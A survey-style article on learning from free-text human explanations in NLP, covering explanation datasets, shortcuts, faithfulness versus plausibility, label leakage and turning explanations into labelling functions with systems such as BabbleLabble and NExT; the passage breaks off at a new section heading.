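# Learning from free-text human explanations, and whether explanations name the features a model uses

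## Free-text explanations, shortcuts and faithfulness

Learning from free-text explanations is an area of natural language processing in which people who label training data also write down why each label is right. Researchers collect these reasons in the hope that a model can learn more from them than from labels alone, and because a model that writes its own reasons may be easier to check. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets of textual explanations, most of them recent at the time. Researchers also study whether the reasons a model writes have anything to do with how it reached its answer, since a model can learn to write the reasons people give without using them.

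### An example

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) gives a typical example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premise is "A couple play in the tide with their young son," and the hypothesis is "The family is sitting down for dinner." The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is "The family cannot simultaneously be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner."

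The explanation contains much information that the label does not. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and the label makes sense only if the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene; otherwise the family could swim first and eat later. The word "simultaneously" expresses that assumption. The explanation also treats the couple and their son as "the family", which a reader given only the label would have to infer.

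A free-text explanation, also called a free-text rationale or natural language explanation, gives the reason for an input's label in one or more sentences of ordinary language. A highlight, or extractive rationale, consists only of words marked in the input. For this pair, an annotator might mark "play in the tide" and "sitting down for dinner", and the reader would have to work out why the two phrases clash. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that highlights cannot justify a neutral label in SNLI, and that they cannot mark the reason for a "no attack" label in a dataset of personal attacks, because that reason is the absence of abuse.

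### Shortcuts

A feature is any property of the input that can affect a model's prediction, from a single word to a concept such as a patient's age. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue.

SNLI contains many shortcuts. Ross and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the training data goes with each label, using a z-statistic, which grows as the association moves further from chance. They counted anything above 2 as a cue and found 3,496. "Sleeping" scores about 81 and "nobody" about 68, both for contradiction. The strongest cue on their list, with a score of about 140, is word overlap. When at least 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the label tends to be entailment.

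The way SNLI was built makes such cues unsurprising. Crowdworkers received a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels (*NILE*, 2020). A worker who needs a contradiction quickly can write that nobody is there, or that the person in the photo is asleep. The resulting cues let a model do much of the task without seeing the caption. Gururangan and colleagues, cited in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), found that a classifier reading only the hypothesis picks the right label 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among three balanced labels.

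These shortcuts do not give the right answer for the dinner pair. Only one of the hypothesis's seven words, "the", appears in the premise, so word overlap does not suggest entailment. The hypothesis also contains "for", a strong cue for neutral, so a model relying on that word would get the pair wrong. But suppose the hypothesis were "The family is sleeping." A model could now answer "contradiction" from the word "sleeping" alone, and would give the same answer if the premise described the family in bed. If asked for a reason, it could still write that the family cannot be playing in the tide and sleeping at the same time, because it can copy from the premise and its training data contains thousands of human explanations in that form. Ordinary training rewards the model for producing the right label and an explanation worded like the human's, but does not check that both came from the same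 features.

Camburu and colleagues offered some evidence that explanations are harder to fake than labels. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to write the explanation and the other to predict the label, then graded the first 100 test examples by hand. The label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored 6.83, with partial credit for incomplete reasons. This is a small test of an early architecture, but the gap is wide, and it shows that the hypothesis seldom contains enough to write a correct reason. The result does not rule out the sleeping case, because a model in normal use also sees the premise and can take the label from the cue and the explanation from the premise.

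### Three meanings of "explanation"

Much confusion in this field comes from using "explanation" to mean why the label is right, why the annotator chose it, or why the model predicted it.

The dinner pair is a contradiction because of what the two sentences mean and because people do not dine in the surf. A model may have answered "contradiction" for a different reason, such as the presence of a single word. The annotator's reasoning is separate from both, and it is harder to recover than one might expect. The worker who wrote the dinner sentence had been asked to write a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues later showed workers the finished pairs with their labels and asked for reasons. The writer of an explanation therefore did not choose the label, and the explanation does not record how it was chosen.

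According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, dataset builders often ask people to explain labels that other people or a system assigned, assuming the explainer agrees with them. If the explainer has doubts, the explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having the same person supply both the label and the explanation, or at least asking explainers whether they accept the label. They also doubt that people can explain every task, even after training, and give detecting deception and predicting reoffending as hard cases.

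*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) divides explanations of why a label is right into proximal mechanisms, evidence and procedures. Proximal mechanisms give part of the causal story behind a label, evidence only points at the relevant text, and procedures tell the reader how to find the label. "The words 'and his wife' are between person 1 and person 2" is a procedure. The dinner explanation is closer to a mechanism, though a partial one, since it assumes the reader knows where people eat.

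*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses "explanation" to mean what a person would write in answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" This describes nearly all the training data in this field fairly well. Because the question is about the label, a model trained on the answers learns to produce reasons for labels. When the model produces a reason for its own prediction, readers will naturally take the text as a report on the model, but whether it is one still has to be tested.

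### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. The sentence about the sleeping family is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the word "sleeping". Jacovi and Goldberg discuss almost exactly this kind of system, in which a component learns to write explanations from human-written ones, and say that plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

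Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because the raters don't know how the model reached its answer. Comparing the explanation with a human-written reason has the same problem. Suppose that, for the dinner pair, a model wrongly answers "neutral" because the hypothesis contains "for". A faithful explanation would cite that word. A grader looking for a good argument would mark the explanation down, even though it correctly describes why the model gave its answer.

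An explanation can help its users without identifying the features the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours input words by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with coloured punctuation and would make better decisions, but they still would not know which words had influenced the answer.

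What would count as a proper test is less clear, because the definition does not specify what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
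- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the parts an explanation marks as important should change the prediction.

They do not endorse all three. The first is plainly open to dispute, because a model that relies on the word "sleeping" and one that compares the scenes could give the same answer for every pair in a test set.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means the two will always differ on some inputs. Researchers can therefore find a counterexample to any method, but they learn little from it. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of the input space. A model's explanations might, for instance, be fairly faithful on pairs without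 a strong cue and much less faithful on pairs that contain "nobody". This seems the right question, but answering it requires a scale, which they left others to construct, and that work is unfinished. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that no one can observe a ground truth for a model's reasoning, and that it remains unclear whether current tests measure faithfulness or something narrower. Sun also distinguishes both properties from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a person do a task.

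### Where the explanations come from

Three datasets recur throughout this research. The largest is e-SNLI, in which Camburu and colleagues added explanations to SNLI's roughly 570,000 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label. They marked the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using those words. Camburu and colleagues asked them to focus on the less obvious reasons for the label and to write explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women". Workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis missing from the premise for entailment, but needed only one good reason for the other labels. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11 per cent of explanations that only fitted the two sentences into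 a template. In a hand-graded sample of 1,000, the error rate was just under 10 per cent overall and nearly 20 per cent for entailment.

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) contains explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations from an existing dataset, CommonsenseQA. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed workers the question, the options and the correct answer, and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the dataset's own answer, not a model's prediction. Workers highlighted words in the question and then wrote an explanation of at least four words. Only one worker explained each question, and quality suffered. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the incorrect explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" occurs for 529 different questions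 in the second version of CoS-E, and that some researchers consider CoS-E unusable.

Aggarwal and colleagues published a replacement, ECQA, in 2021, with new explanations for the same 10,962 questions. According to *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), CoS-E explanations tend to link the question to the correct answer, while ECQA explanations add background knowledge. ECQA also addresses the wrong options. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the question is where to get a dog. The "positive" explanation describes what a pet store sells, the "negative" one goes through the park, the rug and the other wrong answers, and the "freeflow" version merges the two into a paragraph.

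### Label leakage

Because the writers knew the label, their wording often gives it away, and a reader can guess the label from the explanation alone. This is called label leakage. Even without the dinner pair, "cannot simultaneously be" is enough to suggest a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on only the explanations, and it predicted the correct label 96.83 per cent of the time on SNLI's test set, compared with about 84 per cent for their standard model, which reads the premise and hypothesis. They add that an explanation need not reveal the label, since "A woman is a person" could support an entailment or a contradiction, depending on the pair. But people explaining SNLI labels mostly use patterns specific to each label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment.

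The explanations in CoS-E give away the answer more directly. Rajani and colleagues found that 58 per cent of those in its first version contain the correct answer. A model given the human explanation but not the question chose correctly among three options 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a model given the question but no explanation. They present the explanation-based scores as an upper bound and call the comparison unfair.

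A good reason should point towards its conclusion, so leakage is not always a fault in an explanation. But it can make test results misleading. If a model receives human explanations at test time and its accuracy jumps, the improvement may come from explanations that more or less state the answer.

### Targets, inputs and priors

Hase and Bansal sort the ways of using explanations by where they enter the mathematics of training. Write X for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let Z stand for extra information, such as an explanation, that may not be available when the model makes its prediction. Then

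$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto \int p(Y \mid Z, X, \theta)\, p(Z \mid X)\, p(\theta)\, dZ$$

The left side is how credible a parameter setting is given the data, and training searches for the most credible one. On the right, p(Y | Z, X, θ) is how well a model with those parameters predicts the labels from the inputs and the extra text. The integral averages this over the possible extra texts, weighting each by p(Z | X), its probability given the input. The prior, p(θ), gives some parameter settings more weight than others before taking the labels into account.

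An explanation can also serve as a *target*, in the role of Y, so that the model must output both "contradiction" and the sentence about the tide and the dinner. Hase and Bansal surveyed work of this kind and found that none of it had improved accuracy on the task. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations with so little effect on the rest of its behaviour. However, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about which features a model uses, because a shortcut and a sound rule can produce the same score.

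As an *input*, the explanation takes the place of X or Z, and the model reads it before answering. A person can write one for each new case, but this takes work and probably leaks the answer. Alternatively, the system can generate an explanation or retrieve one written for an earlier example. Hase and Bansal favoured retrieval, which worked on their artificial task but did not improve results on three real datasets.

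An explanation used as a *prior* shapes p(θ). This requires interpreting the explanation with a designed or learned procedure that turns it into a preference among models, such as a preference for models that attend to "tide" and "dinner" and ignore "for". Hase and Bansal also count automatic labelling as a prior, because a rule extracted from an explanation is used to label new examples, and training on these examples pulls the model towards that rule.

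The boundaries between these uses of explanations are loose. In a one-variable regression, a teacher can move the fitted slope to any value by adding one well-chosen data point, which is a target, or by changing the prior. Hase and Bansal offer this as an illustration and do not claim to have proved anything similar for neural networks. In practice, the uses differ in how much of the explanation's effect an outsider can inspect. An outsider can read an extracted rule, run it and count its mistakes, so labelling rules are a good place to start, before explanations as targets, as inputs and as constraints on features.

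## Turning explanations into labelling functions

A labelling function is a small program that looks at an example and either gives it a label or abstains. Suppose the task is to decide whether a news sentence presents two people as married. One function might answer "yes" if the words "her husband" come just before the second name, and abstain otherwise. It will make mistakes, and it will abstain on most sentences. Weak supervision means running many such functions over unlabelled text and training a classifier on the resulting noisy labels, instead of on a few careful ones. Labelling functions are usually short pieces of Python, so experts who can't program have trouble writing them. But an annotator who explains a label in a sentence has often already stated such a rule, and the sentence then has to be translated into code.

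### Explanations as features

Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017), in *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, translated explanations of email categories into programs, though they did not use the programs to label anything. Crowdworkers wrote 1,030 emails in seven categories, such as meeting requests and reminders to oneself. Workers also wrote 235 statements meant to teach a computer the categories, for example "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject". Each statement describes a whole category, whereas an e-SNLI explanation justifies a single label.

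A semantic parser, which is a program that converts ordinary sentences into a formal language, turns each statement into a test that is true or false of any email. The results of these tests become features for a classifier. Since nobody tells the system which reading of a statement is correct, it adds up the possibilities:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x, S)$$

Here x is an email, y its label, S the set of statements, and z a list recording which statements hold for that email. The first factor is the classifier and the second is the parser. Training alternates between estimating z and refitting the parser and classifier to those estimates. The estimation step favours values of z that fit a likely reading of the statements and help separate the category from the others.

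This saves people from writing out the formal meaning of every statement, but it means that the parser chooses a reading partly by how useful it is for classification. If a misreading happens to separate reminders from meeting requests, training pushes the parser towards it. The better version of the system matched the hand-written reading exactly for only 30 per cent of statements, although Srivastava and colleagues observed that many of the other readings gave strongly correlated results.

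Srivastava and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). With ten labelled examples, the system averaged 59.8 out of 100. They describe this as a 30 per cent relative improvement over other methods, which is the improvement over a classifier that uses single words (45.5). The improvement is 23 per cent over one that also uses word pairs (48.7), and 15 per cent over one that uses only the statements about keywords (52.2). About a quarter of the statements, such as one about "weird addresses", went beyond the formal language, and the system in effect ignored them.

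When statements are used this way, the classifier still has to learn from ten labelled emails how much weight to give each one, and a thousand unlabelled emails would add nothing. In a follow-up, *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) trained classifiers without labelled examples. They did this by interpreting words such as "usually" and "always", which their first system had ignored, as statements of probability about unlabelled data.

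### From a sentence to many candidate programs

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, used the parsed explanations to label new data. They tested their system, BabbleLabble, on relation extraction, which means deciding whether a sentence asserts a particular relation between two things it mentions. The relations were marriage between two people in a news sentence (Spouse), a chemical causing a disease (Disease), and a kinase, a type of enzyme, acting on a protein (Protein).

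An annotator reads an example, labels it and writes down why. One Spouse example is about Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator who received a €16,000 tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The annotator wrote, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

This explanation gives a procedure for finding the label but does not define marriage. BabbleLabble depends on explanations of this type. Its parser could not use the e-SNLI explanation that a family cannot be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner at once, because it has no rule for what people can do simultaneously.

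The parser consists of 200 rule templates and needs no training. Some rules turn words into symbols, and others combine symbols into larger ones. "Her husband" becomes a string to look for, "within three words of" becomes a distance test, and "person 2" becomes the second name in the sentence. Together they form a condition, and "True, because" turns it into a function that returns "yes" whenever the condition holds. Other rules cover counting, capital letters, word order, and names of people or places. The parser can skip words it does not recognise, so it can still parse some explanations that contain typing errors.

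None of the grammar's rules refers to marriages or chemicals, and the same grammar served all three tasks. However, the later comparisons leave out the work of building it. Hancock and colleagues first collected 500 Spouse explanations from crowdworkers and added support for the most common expressions in them. They also gave annotators a list of the operations the parser supported, with an example of each.

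Ordinary sentences are ambiguous, and the parser returns every reading that covers the explanation rather than trying to choose the best one. For instance, if an annotator writes that "his wife" is right before person 2, "right" can mean "immediately" or "to the right". Thirty Spouse explanations produced 156 candidate functions, of which only 10 per cent matched a manual translation.

### Filtering out bad readings

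BabbleLabble removes most of the wrong candidates without needing more labels. Its semantic filter runs each function on the example the annotator was explaining. The annotator has already labelled that example, so a function that gives it a different label must come from an incorrect parse or a mistaken explanation. The filter eliminates the "to the right" reading above, because "his wife" is to the left of person 2.

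A second group of filters, which Hancock and colleagues call pragmatic, tests how the functions behave on the whole training set. These filters discard any function that gives every example the same label, such as one that only checks whether the sentence contains two people, since every example does. They also discard functions that label the training set exactly as another function does, or that are otherwise correlated with another. If several readings of one explanation survive, BabbleLabble keeps the one whose function labels the fewest examples.

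On Spouse, the semantic filter removed 19 of the 156 candidates and the pragmatic filters removed 118. Of the 19 left, 84 per cent, or about 16, were correct. Roughly the same number were correct before filtering, so the filters removed almost no correct candidates. But since BabbleLabble keeps at most one function per explanation, at least 11 of the 30 explanations contributed no function. When an explanation failed to yield a correct function, it was nearly always because it used a phrasing the parser could not handle, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" in place of "X comes before Y". Later systems address this with looser matching or with language models that write the functions.

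Without the filters, the final classifier's average F1 across the three tasks falls from 46.6 to 31.2. Most of this drop comes from Spouse, which falls from 50.1 to 15.7, while Disease loses only 2.5 points. Hancock and colleagues also simulated a perfect parser by translating the explanations by hand, which gave an average of 46.8. So with the filters in place, better parsing of these 30 explanations would barely raise the average.

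### Combining the votes

The surviving functions overlap and contradict one another. BabbleLabble combines their votes using data programming, which Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Data Programming*. This method estimates each example's unknown true label together with the reliability of each function.

Let Λ be the table of votes, where Λ<sub>i,j</sub> is 1 if function i says "yes" to example j, −1 if it says "no", and 0 if it abstains. Let Y be the list of true labels, with y<sub>j</sub> equal to 1 or −1. The model has two terms, called factors, for each function and example:

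$$\phi^{\text{Lab}}_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}\{\Lambda_{i,j} \neq 0\} \qquad \phi^{\text{Acc}}_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}\{\Lambda_{i,j} = y_j\}$$

The first is 1 when the function votes and 0 when it abstains. The second is 1 when its vote is right. Collecting the factors for example j into a list φ<sub>j</sub>, the probability of the votes and labels together is

$$p_w(\Lambda, Y) = Z_w^{-1} \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot \phi_j(\Lambda, Y)\Big)$$

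where n is the number of examples, w contains a weight for every factor, and Z<sub>w</sub> scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The weight on a function's accuracy factor has a simple meaning. If the function is right with probability α whenever it votes, the weight is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, ln(α/(1 − α)). The weights on the first kind of factor describe how often each function votes, and they cancel out when the model compares "yes" with "no".

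Suppose three functions have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and they vote yes, no and no on a sentence. A majority vote gives "no". Weighting each vote by the log-odds of its function's accuracy gives a total of 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41, or about 0.94, in favour of "yes". This corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.94</sup>) ≈ 0.72 for "yes". Multiplying probabilities gives the same answer. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if the true label is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is "no", so the probability of "yes" is 0.108/0.150 = 0.72.

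This calculation assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before any votes are counted, because the formula has no term for how common each label is. In the Spouse test data, only 8 per cent of pairs are married. With that as the starting probability, the same three votes would give "yes" a probability of about 0.18.

The accuracies themselves have to come from somewhere, and the system has no true labels to check the functions against. It chooses the weights that make the observed votes most probable, adding up over all possible labellings:

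$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; -\log \sum_{Y} p_w(\Lambda, Y)$$

Votes alone can reveal which labelling functions are more accurate. Suppose the three functions are right 90, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, always vote, and make their errors independently. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The first and third agree 58 per cent of the time, and the second and third 54 per cent. We can count these agreements without knowing any of the true labels.

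A function's advantage over guessing is a = 2α − 1, where α is its accuracy. For any two independent functions, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their advantages, so the three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the first function's advantage, 0.64. Its advantage is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9, the figure we started with. An advantage of −0.8 would also fit these products, so one has to assume that the functions are mostly better than chance.

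The weak point is the assumption that labelling functions are independent. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), whose software BabbleLabble uses for this step, gives an extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99 per cent of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates that the identical five are always right and the other five are no better than chance. Snorkel can detect and model correlated functions, but the formula in the BabbleLabble paper has no factor for correlation, so only the filters address the problem. Two annotators who both mention "husband" in slightly different conditions could still get more influence than they should.

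The gain from weighting votes, rather than taking a simple majority, depends on the data. Weighting can change the outcome only where functions disagree, which is rare when most examples have a single vote. With very many votes per example, the majority is nearly always right already. In the Snorkel experiments, weighting made the labels 4.4 percentage points more accurate on a Spouse task with an average of 1.4 votes per example, but only 0.1 points more accurate on a chemistry task. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, compared four ways of combining votes and found that majority voting and a method from 1979 did best. *SALUS* (2026) still estimates functions' accuracies from their agreements, to find wrong answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. Its functions draw on different types of evidence, and their votes are nearly uncorrelated.

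### Training the final classifier

BabbleLabble uses the combined votes to train a separate classifier, although they could serve as predictions directly. The classifier is a logistic regression whose features are the words, parts of speech and grammatical relations around the two names. Training weights the loss by the probability of each label. If a sentence has probability 0.72 of being "yes", its contribution to the loss is 0.72 times the penalty for the classifier's output if "yes" were correct, plus 0.28 times the penalty if "no" were correct.

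This second stage lets the system label examples on which every function abstains. Ratner and colleagues give a case from the medical literature, "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." None of their 33 functions voted on whether magnesium caused the condition, but a neural network trained on the combined labels correctly identified it as a cause. In BabbleLabble, the final classifier scores an average of 4.3 F1 points higher than the combined votes alone.

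The theory behind the method does not fully explain this gain. Ratner and colleagues proved in the 2016 paper that, with a fixed set of functions, adding unlabelled examples reduces error at the same rate as adding hand-labelled ones normally would. One condition of the proof is that, once the votes are known, the text's features provide no further information about the label. If that were true, a classifier that uses the text could improve on the votes only by correcting for badly estimated weights, and it would have no basis for a prediction when all the functions abstain. The condition seems to fail in the cases where the second stage is most useful.

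Having unlabelled data to draw on is also the main advantage over Srivastava and colleagues' approach. Hancock and colleagues used the same parsed explanations first as features and then as labelling functions, and average F1 was 37.1 for features and 46.6 for functions. They used their own parser for both, so the comparison does not test the earlier system, which had a jointly trained parser. Parser mistakes account for a good part of the gap. With perfect parses, features reach 42.3 and functions 46.8, and on the Disease task features score slightly higher, 43.8 to 43.2.

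### What thirty explanations are worth

Hancock and colleagues compared a classifier trained using 30 explanations with classifiers trained using different numbers of ordinary labels. The table gives each classifier's F1 score.

| Training input | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 30 labels | 15.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
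| 150 labels | 16.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – |

According to the paper's abstract, users can train comparable classifiers "from 5–100× faster" with explanations. Those factors are ratios of labels to explanations, and they ignore the extra time it takes to write an explanation. On average, collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels. On Protein, it takes about 150 labels to match 30 explanations, so explanations are 2.5 times faster, half the factor of 5 in the abstract. On Disease, they are about 17 times faster. On Spouse, it takes between 3,000 and 10,000 labels to match them, so explanations are at least 50 times faster.

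The impressive Spouse figure is probably due in large part to how rare the positive cases are. If 8 per cent of pairs are married, 30 random labels will include two or three couples, which is very little for a classifier to learn from. An annotator who explains one of them supplies a rule that can find others. The Disease result also needs caution, because its "explanations" began as Python labelling functions that researchers had written for an earlier project, and someone then translated them into English. These rules are probably better than those an annotator would think of while labelling, and the comparison leaves out the time it took to devise them.

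Training on ordinary labels works better than using explanations once there are enough labels. On Protein, 300 are enough, and 1,000 give a lead of more than 10 points. BabbleLabble also used many labels itself. Hancock and colleagues tuned its settings on a labelled development set of 2,796 examples for Spouse, 773 for Disease and 1,011 for Protein. They tuned the ordinary classifiers on the same sets, so the comparison is fair. But a user who had those 1,011 Protein labels could have trained on them and, going by the table, scored around 57 instead of 47. For Disease the two options look about equal, and only for Spouse would the explanations still be clearly ahead. In practice the user would have to hold back some of the labels for tuning, so training on the rest would do slightly worse than this.

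The same problem affects weak supervision more widely. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) examined eight standard datasets and found that training directly on the labels set aside for tuning beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case. Without any such labels, the methods did no better than the noisy labels they started from.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the standard datasets were too easy. They measured how many careful labels ordinary training needs to catch up with a weakly supervised model, including one that trains further on the same careful labels. On four of six older tasks, it needed fewer than 200. It needed more than 1,000 to sort bank customers' queries into 77 types, or product reviews into 31 categories. On unfair terms in online contracts, where a law student wrote the functions, even all 200 available labels were not enough. After the team revised the functions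 for chemical and protein relations with advice from a doctoral student, ordinary training needed 1,600 labels to catch up in F1, up from about 800.

All of these functions were written directly as code, so the study did not test translating explanations into code. Its results suggest that explanations might be worth collecting for tasks with many classes or classes of very unequal size, or where each label needs an expert.

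### What the classifier learns from the reasons

One Spouse annotator labelled a pair as married because "husband" occurs right before person 1. The correct translation of that rule was right only 13.6 per cent of the time, not much better than the 8 per cent from calling every pair married. Changing "person 1" to "person 2" raised its accuracy to 66.2 per cent. This is probably because the wife is usually named before a phrase like "her husband Gordon", so when "husband" precedes the first name, the second name often belongs to somebody else.

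Hancock and colleagues found this better rule by randomly changing one element of a correct function at a time and scoring the results on the test set, not through a parser error. They found an improvement for 57 per cent of the functions they started from. Some of these improvements must be luck, since they tried several changes and used the test data to choose, but luck can hardly explain a jump of 50 points. The annotator's reason was true of the sentence they were labelling but made a poor rule for other sentences, so even a perfectly faithful translation of human reasons can produce poor labelling functions.

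The final classifier never receives the explanations. It is trained on sentences and probabilities, so it can use any feature that goes with high probabilities. On Disease, two of its most heavily weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of" between the chemical and the disease. None of those words occurs in the explanations for that task. "Could produce a" is a sensible sign of causation that the annotator did not mention, and the second stage is meant to find such phrases. But it would pick up a spurious cue just as readily if the cue appeared often enough in the sentences that the functions labelled "yes". Hancock and colleagues could see these phrases only because the classifier was a logistic regression, whose weights can be read as a list of features, unlike those of a large neural network.

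A classifier can also rely too heavily on the reason it was given. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, studied a simple kind of labelling function that assigns a topic to any document containing a chosen keyword. If "windows" is a keyword for computing, a post complaining about pointless car options is labelled "Computer" because it mentions power windows. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate "windows" with computing and becomes confident about the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

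Dong and colleagues showed that the pattern of the errors caused more trouble than their number. They made a second dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels in every class, but scattered the errors at random. A classifier trained on this version was confident mainly where the label was correct. They then trained a classifier on the original keyword labels, with the keywords deleted from the documents, and used its confidence to select the more reliable half of the labels. On a collection of newsgroup posts, a classifier trained on the selected half reached an F1 of 86.4, compared with 80.1 for one trained on all the keyword labels.

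Hiding the word that a person gave as the reason improved the classifier, because it had to learn from the rest of the text. BabbleLabble's functions check positions and distances as well as words, so its classifier might not rely on a single word as easily, but Dong and colleagues did not test such rules. In both systems, though, the labels record which examples a rule picked out, not what the rule checked for. A classifier trained on them can learn "husband" alone, the whole phrase in its place, or other wording that tends to appear in the same sentences, and the training does not show which of these the annotator had in mind.

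## Replacing the hand-built parser with soft matching and language models

BabbleLabble's parser misses phrasings that its grammar does not cover, and the functions it produces check for exact words and distances. A rule that checks for "her husband" within three words of person 2 abstains if the text has "her spouse" instead, or if the name comes four words after "her husband". Researchers have since loosened the matching, trained neural networks to do the parsing, and used language models to write the functions, often without a human explanation.

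### Matching a rule softly

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the matching soft in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*. Their system, NExT, still starts from a parsed explanation, but it scores how well each sentence satisfies the rule on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas BabbleLabble's functions either vote or abstain. NExT splits the rule into clauses and evaluates them with four modules. One matches strings, one checks counts and distances, one handles true-or-false conditions, and one combines the results using logical operations such as "and". The string module contains a neural network that can find both the keyword and words similar to it. Qin and colleagues trained this network using random spans of consecutive words from the training data as search queries.

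A strict function for the "her husband" rule abstains on the sentence "Anna Berg thanked her spouse, the newly retired engineer Paul Berg" because the phrase "her husband" doesn't appear. In a soft version, with scores made up for illustration, the string module might pick "her spouse" as the best match and score it 0.9. Four words separate "her spouse" from "Paul", one more than the rule allows, so the counting module might score the distance 0.8 instead of rejecting the match. If the last module multiplies the two scores, the sentence gets 0.72. It can be used as a probable example of marriage, with less weight than an exact match.

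Soft matching can be too permissive. "Husband" and "brother" appear in similar sentences, so a network that learns similarity from context may accept one for the other. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that training on random spans does not teach word meanings well.

Qin and colleagues tested NExT on TACRED, a standard relation extraction dataset. Their annotators worked twice as fast when they gave only labels, so they gave the competing methods twice as many labelled examples. They report that NExT still had the highest F1. This is a fairer comparison than the one behind BabbleLabble's headline speed-up. However, NExT does not help when an explanation cannot be parsed.

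### Training a network to parse

Papanikolaou (2021), in *Teach me how to Label*, replaced the grammar with T5, a pretrained model that maps text to text. He collected labelling functions from public code on GitHub and wrote several English descriptions of each, which gave 193 pairs of descriptions and functions. He trained T5 on half of the pairs to turn descriptions into Python and tested it on the other half. The best version also trained on CoNaLa, a larger dataset that pairs English descriptions with short pieces of Python.

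This version scored 39 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference answer. Its accuracy was 5.15 per cent, or about five correct functions in a test set of roughly 97. On CoNaLa itself, Papanikolaou's best model raised the record BLEU score from 32.3 to 35.9 but got only 6.2 per cent of the answers right.

BLEU is a poor measure of whether a labelling function works. Changing "person 1" to "person 2" made the "husband" rule far more accurate, but that edit would barely affect BLEU. Accuracy is probably too strict, because it usually requires an exact match and there are many ways to write the same function. Papanikolaou did not run the generated functions on unlabelled text, which would have shown whether they work. He also wrote the descriptions from finished code, so they are probably more precise than those an annotator would write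 while labelling.

### Asking a language model for code

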